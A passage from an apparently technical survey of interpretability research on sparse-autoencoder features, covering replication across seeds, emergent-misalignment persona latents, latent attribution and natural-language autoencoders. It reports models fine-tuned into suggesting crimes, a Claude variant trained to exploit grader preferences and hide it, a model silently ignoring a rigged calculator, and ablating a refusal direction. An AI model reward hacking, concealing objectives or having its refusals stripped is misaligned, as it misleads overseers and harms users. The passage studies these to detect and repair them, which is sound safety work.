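An obvious objection is that every science faces underdetermination. When several explanations fit the same data, geologists and epidemiologists collect better data. Interpretability researchers can do more than most scientists, since they can record every activation, intervene anywhere and repeat an experiment exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the objection with a result: if some available explanation predicts every response perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations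 but never increase it.

In the examples above, testing the neuron on a female doctor and a male nurse distinguishes its two labels. Measuring length distinguishes directions that have the same effect on praise, and activating latents by hand reveals redundant causes. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that no principled method exists for choosing between such explanations, though they are right that a single steering result is seldom enough.

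But these examples were easy because the experimenter knew that "doctor" and "male" were the competing labels, and that 902 was the other latent. In a real model, the backup may be a combination of latents that matters only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it. The candidates also depend on the method, since SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features.

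More precise matching doesn't always identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a demanding score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how closely a network and a proposed algorithm agree after corresponding interventions on both. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, incompatible algorithms can both score highly, and exhaustive studies of small networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. The score measures how well one candidate does, so to choose between two, the experimenter needs an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

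Where no such intervention is available, a claim of uniqueness depends on an identification assumption, such as that no other latent carries the same signal. Such assumptions are reasonable, and some researchers want papers to disclose them. The assumption also makes the claim easier to refute. Finding a second latent with the same effect would disprove "latent 417 is the cause of praise", but not the weaker claim that latent 417 is a cause of praise.

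How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. If two directions reduce false praise equally well and have the same side effects, an engineer can use either. The choice matters when the inputs change. In the translation example, silencing the neuron would remove "el" from the training sentences whichever label was correct. If the correct label was "male", silencing it would also remove "el" from sentences where the English had stated that the person was a man.

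## Replicating a finding about a feature

Suppose a research group reports that setting latent 417 to zero lowers the share of bad essays that the model praises from 80% to 50%. A second group could check this by rerunning the experiment, training a new SAE on the same model, looking for a flattery latent in another model, or testing the claim without an SAE. Researchers call all of these replication, but a failure means something different in each case.

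| What the second group repeats | What it changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | Nothing except random draws | An error in the code or the report, or a result that depended on lucky samples |
| The feature | The SAE's random seed or training text | The latent depends on how the first group trained its SAE |
| The finding | The language model | The finding doesn't hold in the new model, or the new SAE, prompts or strengths are unsuitable |
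| The conclusion | The method | At least one method rests on a false assumption |

Only a failed rerun directly contradicts the original result. But outsiders can't read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o, so they can't rerun Anthropic's or OpenAI's experiments on those models. They have to use other models to test the best-known findings about features, and a failure there is much harder to interpret.

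### New seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, so that only the seed differed. Because the numbering of latents is arbitrary, they had to pair up the latents of the two SAEs. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity,

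$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\bigl(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\bigr),$$

and ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder's. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For a larger SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and ReLU rather than TopK SAEs.

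Some of the unmatched latents had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A latent with a good label may therefore not appear again in another SAE, although latents found in more SAEs had better scores on average.

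In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because this matching rule ignores the encoder.

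The rare latents, those that almost never reappeared, had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the later layers. Deleting rare latents harmed next-token prediction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. They deleted more of the rare latents to compensate for how seldom these are active. The labels of the rare latents also tended to describe spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable latents.

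Although the rare latents differed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of activation space. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

The directions in the second set are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space, but none has a similarity above 0.67 to any axis. By the 0.7 rule, the SAEs share no features, although either set can reproduce any activation in that space.

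If a new SAE has no counterpart to latent 417, the original result still stands, because anyone can repeat the ablation with the old SAE. But the missing counterpart counts against the claim that 417 is the unit in which the model stores flattery. A defender of that claim could reply that the new SAE divides the same region differently. If so, ablating the new latents that together cover $\mathbf{d}_{417}$ should lower praise by about as much as ablating 417 did, which can be tested.

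Training one new SAE isn't enough to check whether a latent reappears consistently. A latent that reappears in half of all SAEs has a 50% chance of appearing in any one new SAE, but only about a 3% chance of appearing in all five if five are trained.

### The text used to train the SAE

Arditi and colleagues found in thirteen open chat models that a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. They identified the direction by subtracting average activations, without an SAE, which can lack a useful latent for a behaviour because of the text it was trained on. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests, while ablating a random direction of matched size did not.

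Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for this refusal direction with two SAEs trained on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The SAE trained on web text couldn't express the direction as a combination of a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was too general and steered refusals less well than the direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data expressed the direction better, and its refusal latents were better for steering. Both SAEs used activations from the same model, so the first one's failure was not evidence that the model lacked a refusal direction.

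The amount of text matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for a variant of the TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. A latent has an agreed partner if the encoder and decoder pairings match it to the same latent. It is shared if its encoder and decoder similarities to that partner also both exceed 0.7.

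| Training activations | Latents with an agreed partner | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents would reappear. Agreement on a latent's match in another SAE is also only weak evidence that it has reappeared. In one matched pair with moderate similarity, one latent was labeled as medical topics and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

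Replication with a new seed may be even worse than these figures suggest. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random values.

### Making SAEs more stable

Several groups have changed SAE training so that different seeds give more similar latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs more alike across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and initialized a new SAE with them. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

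Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Across three seeds on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents shared by the SAEs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they used for steering, the penalty also killed all but 1,699 of the 16,384 latents. On those figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would do much the same.

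They also report that steering succeeded about twice as often with the penalty (13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3%). They sampled 300 latents from each SAE but steered only those with a valid label, which were all 300 from the ordinary SAE and 185 from the penalised one. If the unlabelled latents count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%, and its difference from the ordinary SAE's rate could easily be due to chance.

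A latent that is stable across runs still has to pass the same steering and ablation tests as any other, because stability alone doesn't make it a better candidate for a cause. If every run used the same fixed random decoder, like those in Korznikov and colleagues' controls, the directions would be identical across runs but unrelated to the model.

### Anthropic's features in Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce two claims from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*: that SAEs produce interpretable features in large models, and that these features can steer the models. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with labels written by a language model.

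#### What reproduced

The basic results replicated. Latent 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. In a small test with four groups of sentences, ranging from unrelated to plainly about coffee, its activation rose from each group to the next. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the latent amplified it wrote about coffee. Suppressing the latent removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Latents for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved consistently with their labels.

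#### What proved fragile

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late ones it had little effect. The right strength varied by latent. Amplifying a latent about coffee and health at a strength of 5 changed the model's favourite drink to coffee, but at 6 the model first named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Amplifying a tennis latent at a strength of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2.

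Whether a latent activated depended on context in ways that couldn't be predicted from its label. A latent labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", didn't activate on the word "coffee" alone but did on "cup of poison". Another, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but activated on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent therefore had a consistent effect, and only its label was wrong.

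Similar labels also did not reliably distinguish latents from one another. Five latents in layer 18 had labels that mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. The latent with the matching label was the most active one for only two of the five sets of terms.

#### How much the failures count against Anthropic's claims

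These examples refute the idea that a label reliably predicts what a latent does. They are weaker evidence about how often steering fails, because Ronge and colleagues chose them by hand and acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern about relying on the method for safety. That is fair, but an engineer can't tell from these examples whether 5% or 95% of latents are usable.

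Some of the erratic steering may come from the experimental design. The published comparisons show only one 70-token continuation for each setting, sampled with some randomness. A small change in the probabilities, caused by steering along any direction, can then turn "baseball" into "soccer". Drawing repeated samples and comparing them with samples steered along a random direction of the same size would show whether the change of sport had anything to do with the tennis latent.

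The strengths are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. Ronge and colleagues say in one place that their coefficient multiplies the latent's current activation, and in another that it multiplies the latent's direction. Templeton and colleagues set each latent to a multiple of its highest activation, so a strength of 2 in Llama needn't be close to a strength of 2 in Claude.

To apply their results to Claude, Ronge and colleagues assume a weak form of universality, the idea that models trained on similar tasks and data develop similar features. Without this assumption, a failure in Llama is little evidence about Claude. Even with it, the comparison is limited because Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million latents, roughly a thousand times as many as each of the Llama SAEs. The positive results are easier to interpret. Coffee steering worked despite these differences, so the basic method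 doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Claude.

Ronge and colleagues' strongest criticism is that Anthropic's claims don't state what proportion of latents behave as labelled. "SAEs produce interpretable features" has the same logical form as the vague flattery claim, so no number of bad features can refute it. A claim that specified the proportion could be refuted.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona latent

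A finding by OpenAI has been tested more thoroughly in other models. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

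They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the model before its chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they tried 15 steering strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents with strong effects.

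The strongest latent was tenth in the ranking, and Wang and colleagues called it "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the subtraction almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice.

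Wang and colleagues chose the latents and measured their effects on the same 44 prompts, so they probably overestimated how much misalignment the latents cause in the original model. The subtraction results are more convincing because they come from models that weren't used to pick the ten latents out of the thousand.

The evidence also doesn't show that the toxic persona latent is the only cause of emergent misalignment. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent produced factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed mixtures of bad behaviour that matched no single latent.

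### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen began a similar project in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), they describe what they found after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice.

Both models had latents very similar to those OpenAI found. One in Llama was active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model wish for a nuclear meltdown. Others represented psychological manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains. Setting ten such latents to zero in one layer substantially reduced misaligned answers in each model without making the text incoherent. Some misalignment remained, and Arditi and Chen don't report the effect of zeroing ten other latents for comparison.

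In response to a reader's question, they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. Of the 200 latents that shifted most in each run, 145 were common to all three runs in Llama and 158 in Qwen. Every run used the same SAE, so this shows that the fine-tuning has a consistent effect on a given dictionary, but not that a new SAE would contain the same latents.

Other parts of the two studies can't be compared directly:

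| | OpenAI | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the SAE | Pre-training text | About 70% pre-training text, 30% chat, 0.5% harmful examples |
| Number of latents | 2.1 million | About 131,000 |
| Where they measured the shift | Average over the conversation | Last token before the answer |
| Main test used to find latents by steering | Graded free text | Questions with two options |

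Llama and GPT-4o have no latents in common, so the two groups could match latents only by their labels and by the text that steering produced. The choice of training text also seems to have mattered more for Llama. When Arditi and Chen trained an SAE for Llama on pre-training text alone, they found far fewer relevant latents, although OpenAI had found the toxic persona latent using that kind of text. This may be because OpenAI's SAE was much larger and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens.

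Arditi and Chen were also surprised that many of their misalignment latents became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, therefore compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. They chose 25 to 39 latents per model, mostly by label, and steered the well-behaved models with them. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers for the strongest latent, at steering strengths that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The last column gives the range across three kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

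| Model | Latents that caused misalignment | Rate with strongest latent | Rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 21–27% |

As a demanding control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, and picked each one's best result in the same way as for the latents chosen by label. The random latents averaged 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20% misaligned answers in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, while the latents chosen by label averaged 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3%. So the effect doesn't come from steering with just any latent that fine-tuning had shifted. The averages also show that most of the latents chosen by label had little effect.

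For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs but chose latents differently. Arditi and Chen had also reported three of the four successful latents in Llama and one of the five in Qwen. This is close to a repeat of the computation, and it largely succeeded for Llama.

The broad claim that latents for bad characters or hostile attitudes can make a well-behaved model misaligned has therefore held up in five models. The narrower claim that a toxic persona latent is the strongest of them has a clear parallel only in Gemma 3, whose strongest latent was active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil assistant. In Gemma 2, the strongest latent was about traditional gender roles, and two others led to political slogans and boasts of world domination.

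How much misalignment a latent caused also didn't predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the latent that caused the most misalignment failed to repair models across the three kinds of fine-tuning. Subtracting a different latent in Gemma 2, the world-domination latent, brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%.

Some support comes from methods other than SAEs. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice. The reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Vetter and colleagues also cite several groups that found directions for misalignment without SAEs. A fault common to SAEs could not explain these results.

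### Fixing the tests in advance

In medicine and psychology, researchers often preregister a study, publishing the hypothesis, the measurements and the analysis before they collect data. In feature research, preregistration would help mainly by limiting the advantage of searching through many latents. Suppose none of 1,000 latents has any effect, the model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, and an experimenter grades 240 answers for each latent. The luckiest latent will typically have eight or nine misaligned answers, a rate of about 3.5%. A search can't produce the 62% in Gemma 3 by luck, but it could easily produce an effect of two or three percentage points.

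Researchers can search for a latent on one set of prompts and then preregister the final test on another, since they can't preregister a test before knowing which latent to test. For emergent misalignment, they could also reserve some fine-tuned models for that test.

Eftekharizadeh's study of whether explanations use an expert's cue comes close to this. The study set its pass marks in advance and reported every method that missed them. Reporting failed methods matters because a reader who sees only the method that worked can't tell how many others failed.

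Reporting failed latents and models is just as useful. Vetter and colleagues counted 25 successes among 126 latents, the kind of figure that Ronge and colleagues found missing from Anthropic's work. Leung reports that the first model chosen for the refusal experiment couldn't be tested.

A preregistered test can still be a poor one. A comparison with a single random direction would be a weak control even if preregistered, as the repeat of Anthropic's evaluation-awareness experiment on GLM-5 suggests. Preregistration also wouldn't correct a wrong label or make an unstable latent reappear.

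Stating the matching rule beforehand would help most when researchers look for a feature in a new model. With 200 shifted latents to choose from and only labels to match them by, they will nearly always find one that resembles a toxic persona, so without such a rule the replication could hardly fail. For example, they might take the three latents whose labels most resemble "toxic persona", as judged by people who haven't seen the steering results, and predict that steering with at least one of them will raise misaligned answers by 10 points more than steering with the best of 50 random latents from the same list.

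## Attempts to debug language models with features

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by comparing GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. Engineers can't always do this, because they may have only the faulty model. The comparison can also mislead them, since the latents whose activations change most may not cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed latent attribution at OpenAI to avoid both problems.

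### Latent attribution

The method needs one model and some prompts that it sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they use the gradient, as in ordinary attribution, to estimate how much less probable each answer would become if they set the activation's component along the latent's direction to its average over many prompts. They then subtract the good answer's estimate from the bad answer's.

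Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. Let $\mathbf{g}_{\text{bad}}$ and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{good}}$ be the slopes of the two answers' log-loss (the negative logarithm of an answer's probability), and let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ be the average activation. The score of latent $i$ at one token is then

$$s_i = \bigl[(\mathbf{g}_{\text{good}} - \mathbf{g}_{\text{bad}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\bigr]\,\bigl[(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\bigr],$$

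which they average over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers. A latent scores high if the activation extends further than usual along its direction and a push in that direction favours the bad answer. A latent that could produce the bad answer but has an ordinary value on these prompts scores near zero.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faults. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first model to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned in unrelated conversations too. They used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to select the 100 latents with the highest scores. Many of these latents' directions favoured tokens obviously connected to misalignment, such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs for that fault and again kept 100 latents.

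They then steered with each latent separately, subtracting it from the faulty model to see whether the fault became rarer and adding it to a separate model without the fault to see whether the fault appeared. GPT-5 graded the misalignment answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the faulty model and the healthy one.

For both faults, the attribution list contained more latents that could reduce or produce the fault, and its average effect was larger. This was a fair test of the method because each list had the same number of attempts and the scores came from slopes alone, so steering could have shown that the high-scoring latents had no more effect than the others.

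The results for individual latents are harder to judge. A fair test would compare the strongest of 100 selected latents with the strongest of 100 random ones, but the charts mark only the typical range of effects from random latents. The average effect of each list doesn't have this problem.

### One latent behind two faults

The same latent had the highest attribution score for both faults. It also produced each fault in a healthy model more strongly than any other latent tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the healthy model initially showed no misalignment.

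The latent's direction favours tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the web text that activates it as long political argument, and the text it produces as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore called it the "provocative" feature. They were surprised that one latent mattered for two such different faults.

It would be a discovery if a general tendency to exaggerate contributed to both faults. Telling a user that a dubious belief is brilliant is a kind of exaggeration, and so is a comically evil answer. The latent would then be a broad cause, and adding it should, for instance, make product descriptions more extravagant without affecting arithmetic.

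The faults may instead reflect how the grader scores style. It may mark violent rhetoric as misaligned whatever the answer recommends, and it may count an emphatic tone as endorsement. An experimenter could check this by having another model rewrite the steered answers in a neutral tone without changing their content, then grading them again. If the faults disappear, the latent changed the model's tone more than its advice.

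The attribution score could also favour this latent on any task. The score multiplies two quantities, so a direction along which activations vary widely can rank high even if the slopes differ only slightly. To test this, one could compute scores for an unrelated contrast, such as long and short answers to the same question. If the provocative latent ranked first there too, we could learn little about either fault from its ranking first for both. Its large steering effects would still need explaining, since a high score can't produce them.

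Both headline figures come from adding the latent to a healthy model, so they don't measure repair either. To repair a faulty model, an engineer would subtract the latent. Vetter and colleagues found that, in Gemma 2 and Qwen, a latent can be very good at producing a fault and poor at removing it.

Many other latents also steered the models towards or away from each fault, so these results don't support the claim that the provocative latent is the only cause. Some of the others may work only because their directions are similar to that of the provocative latent. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the provocative one, steering with it at strength 10 also pushes the activation 5 units along the provocative direction. The scoring method makes this overlap easier to miss because it uses the activation's component along each direction, whether or not the latent is active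 in the SAE.

To test how many of the other directions work independently, researchers could remove the shared part from each and steer with what remains. If most still work, misalignment has several causes or the model can become misaligned in many ways, and an engineer who blocks one may leave the others in place. If few do, the 100 latents contain only a handful of distinct explanations.

### A missing protection

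OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in the same month, used the same SAE but examined 1,000 latents that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, whereas the earlier search had examined those that became more active. It steered each misaligned model with one latent at a time to restore the lost activity.

Several of the latents made the models behave well again. Of the ten strongest, seven related to answering questions, explaining or giving advice. The most effective, which OpenAI named the "assistant persona" feature, was also the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Adding it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other successful latents all increased incoherence. In chats, the assistant persona feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and steering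 with it produces clear, practical advice.

Subtracting many of these assistant latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with the misaligned persona latents could both cause and reduce misalignment. OpenAI interprets the persona latents as actively driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it.

Fine-tuning might therefore cause misalignment by raising the persona latents or by lowering the assistant latent, or misalignment might require both. Latent attribution can't distinguish these explanations, because its score is positive whether its two factors are both positive or both negative. A latent can rank near the top because it promotes the good answer and is unusually inactive, in which case subtracting it would make the model worse.

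An experiment could separate the accounts by changing one kind of latent at a time in the misaligned model, setting it to the value it has in the original model on the same prompt. The accounts predict different results:

| What produces the misalignment | Restore only the assistant latent | Reset only the persona latents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rise in persona latents | Fault remains | Fault disappears |
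| Only the fall in the assistant latent | Fault disappears | Fault remains |
| Both changes together | Fault disappears | Fault disappears |
| Either change on its own | Fault remains | Fault remains |

OpenAI's results most resemble the third row, since both kinds of steering reduced misalignment. But the steering added the assistant latent to every token at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Steering this strong could overcome an active driver even if the latent's ordinary value couldn't. A second test would be to subtract the assistant latent from the original model while adding an amount of the toxic persona latent too small to cause misalignment alone. If the assistant latent protects the model, this combination should make it misaligned.

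The label "assistant persona" also needs testing. The ten strongest latents included one for sad news and one for quotations in official announcements, which suggests that pushing the model towards any sober style might improve its grades without repairing it. Fine-tuning had taught the model to give incorrect advice, so tests should check whether adding the assistant latent makes the advice correct as well as polite.

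### Activations described in words

Hypotheses about a fault can also come from plain English descriptions of a model's activations, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses in place of an SAE's dictionary of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

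The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often include invented details, such as quotations from text that isn't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods. Several of their cases are debugging problems from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6.

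#### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian from early in the prompt, before the first hint of Russian, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

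The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The search could have refuted the hypothesis by finding no faulty examples. Finding them shows that the suspected cause existed, but not that it produced the fault. Retraining the model without those examples would settle that question. A check that needs less compute would be to count the faulty examples in each language and use the counts to predict which languages the model switches to most often.

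#### A tool result the model ignored

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

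They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE latents influence one another and the output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active on the question and influenced the answer more than the latent for the tool's 92. The account also implies that the model should report the calculator's wrong result when a sum is too hard for it to compute without the calculator, and this would be easy to test.

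#### Steering with an edited description

A researcher can also edit a description of a model's activations, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and steer with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt that asked for a random odd number while stating that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and steered with the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

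The edit contained no reference to odd numbers, so it couldn't have worked simply by promoting a word in the description. That explanation remains possible for an earlier experiment on rhyming, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" made the model rhyme with "mouse". Editing an unrelated word in the same description would be a stricter control than the random vector. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

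#### An audit with a known answer

In the cleanest test of NLAs, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed preferences of the models that grade answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the behavior. Agents with an NLA did better than agents without one, and could succeed without seeing the training data. An SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

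### Testing explanations against edited prompts

Faults that researchers plant may be unusually easy to detect, because a hidden objective can show up as a topic unrelated to the conversation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), including three of the NLA researchers, studied faults that arise on their own. They asked whether interpretability tools help predict what a model would do if its prompt were slightly different.

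One of their examples is a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. Given code with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, the model said in 26 of 30 answers that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers. This result supports the explanation that the original names had misled the model. If the mistake had stayed as common after the change, that would have been evidence against the explanation.

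The researchers produced thousands of such experiments automatically, mostly from real user conversations. They turned each into a claim that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only true claims where the rate had moved by at least 50 points and false claims where it had moved by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought each worth testing.

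Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its input always included the conversation, and in some runs it could also query one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an SAE that listed the 15 most active latents, with their labels, at each chosen token; an NLA; and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools helped distinguish true claims from false ones. The researchers measured AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Consulting a tool changed it by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The conclusion was the same with other predictors, with a second model under study, and after a night of automated prompt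 tuning.

The predictor used the tools' output, but misleading information in it cancelled out the useful information. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. For claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor had to guess whether the behaviour depended on that part of the prompt.

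Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering or patching, which would have come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't count against causal claims that rest on interventions, such as OpenAI's. They also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, whereas engineers might most want an interpretability tool when no edit to the prompt could reveal the cause. But they argue, reasonably, that if a tool fails when researchers can check the answer, that is a bad sign for cases where they can't.

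### Thinking of a cause and picking the right one

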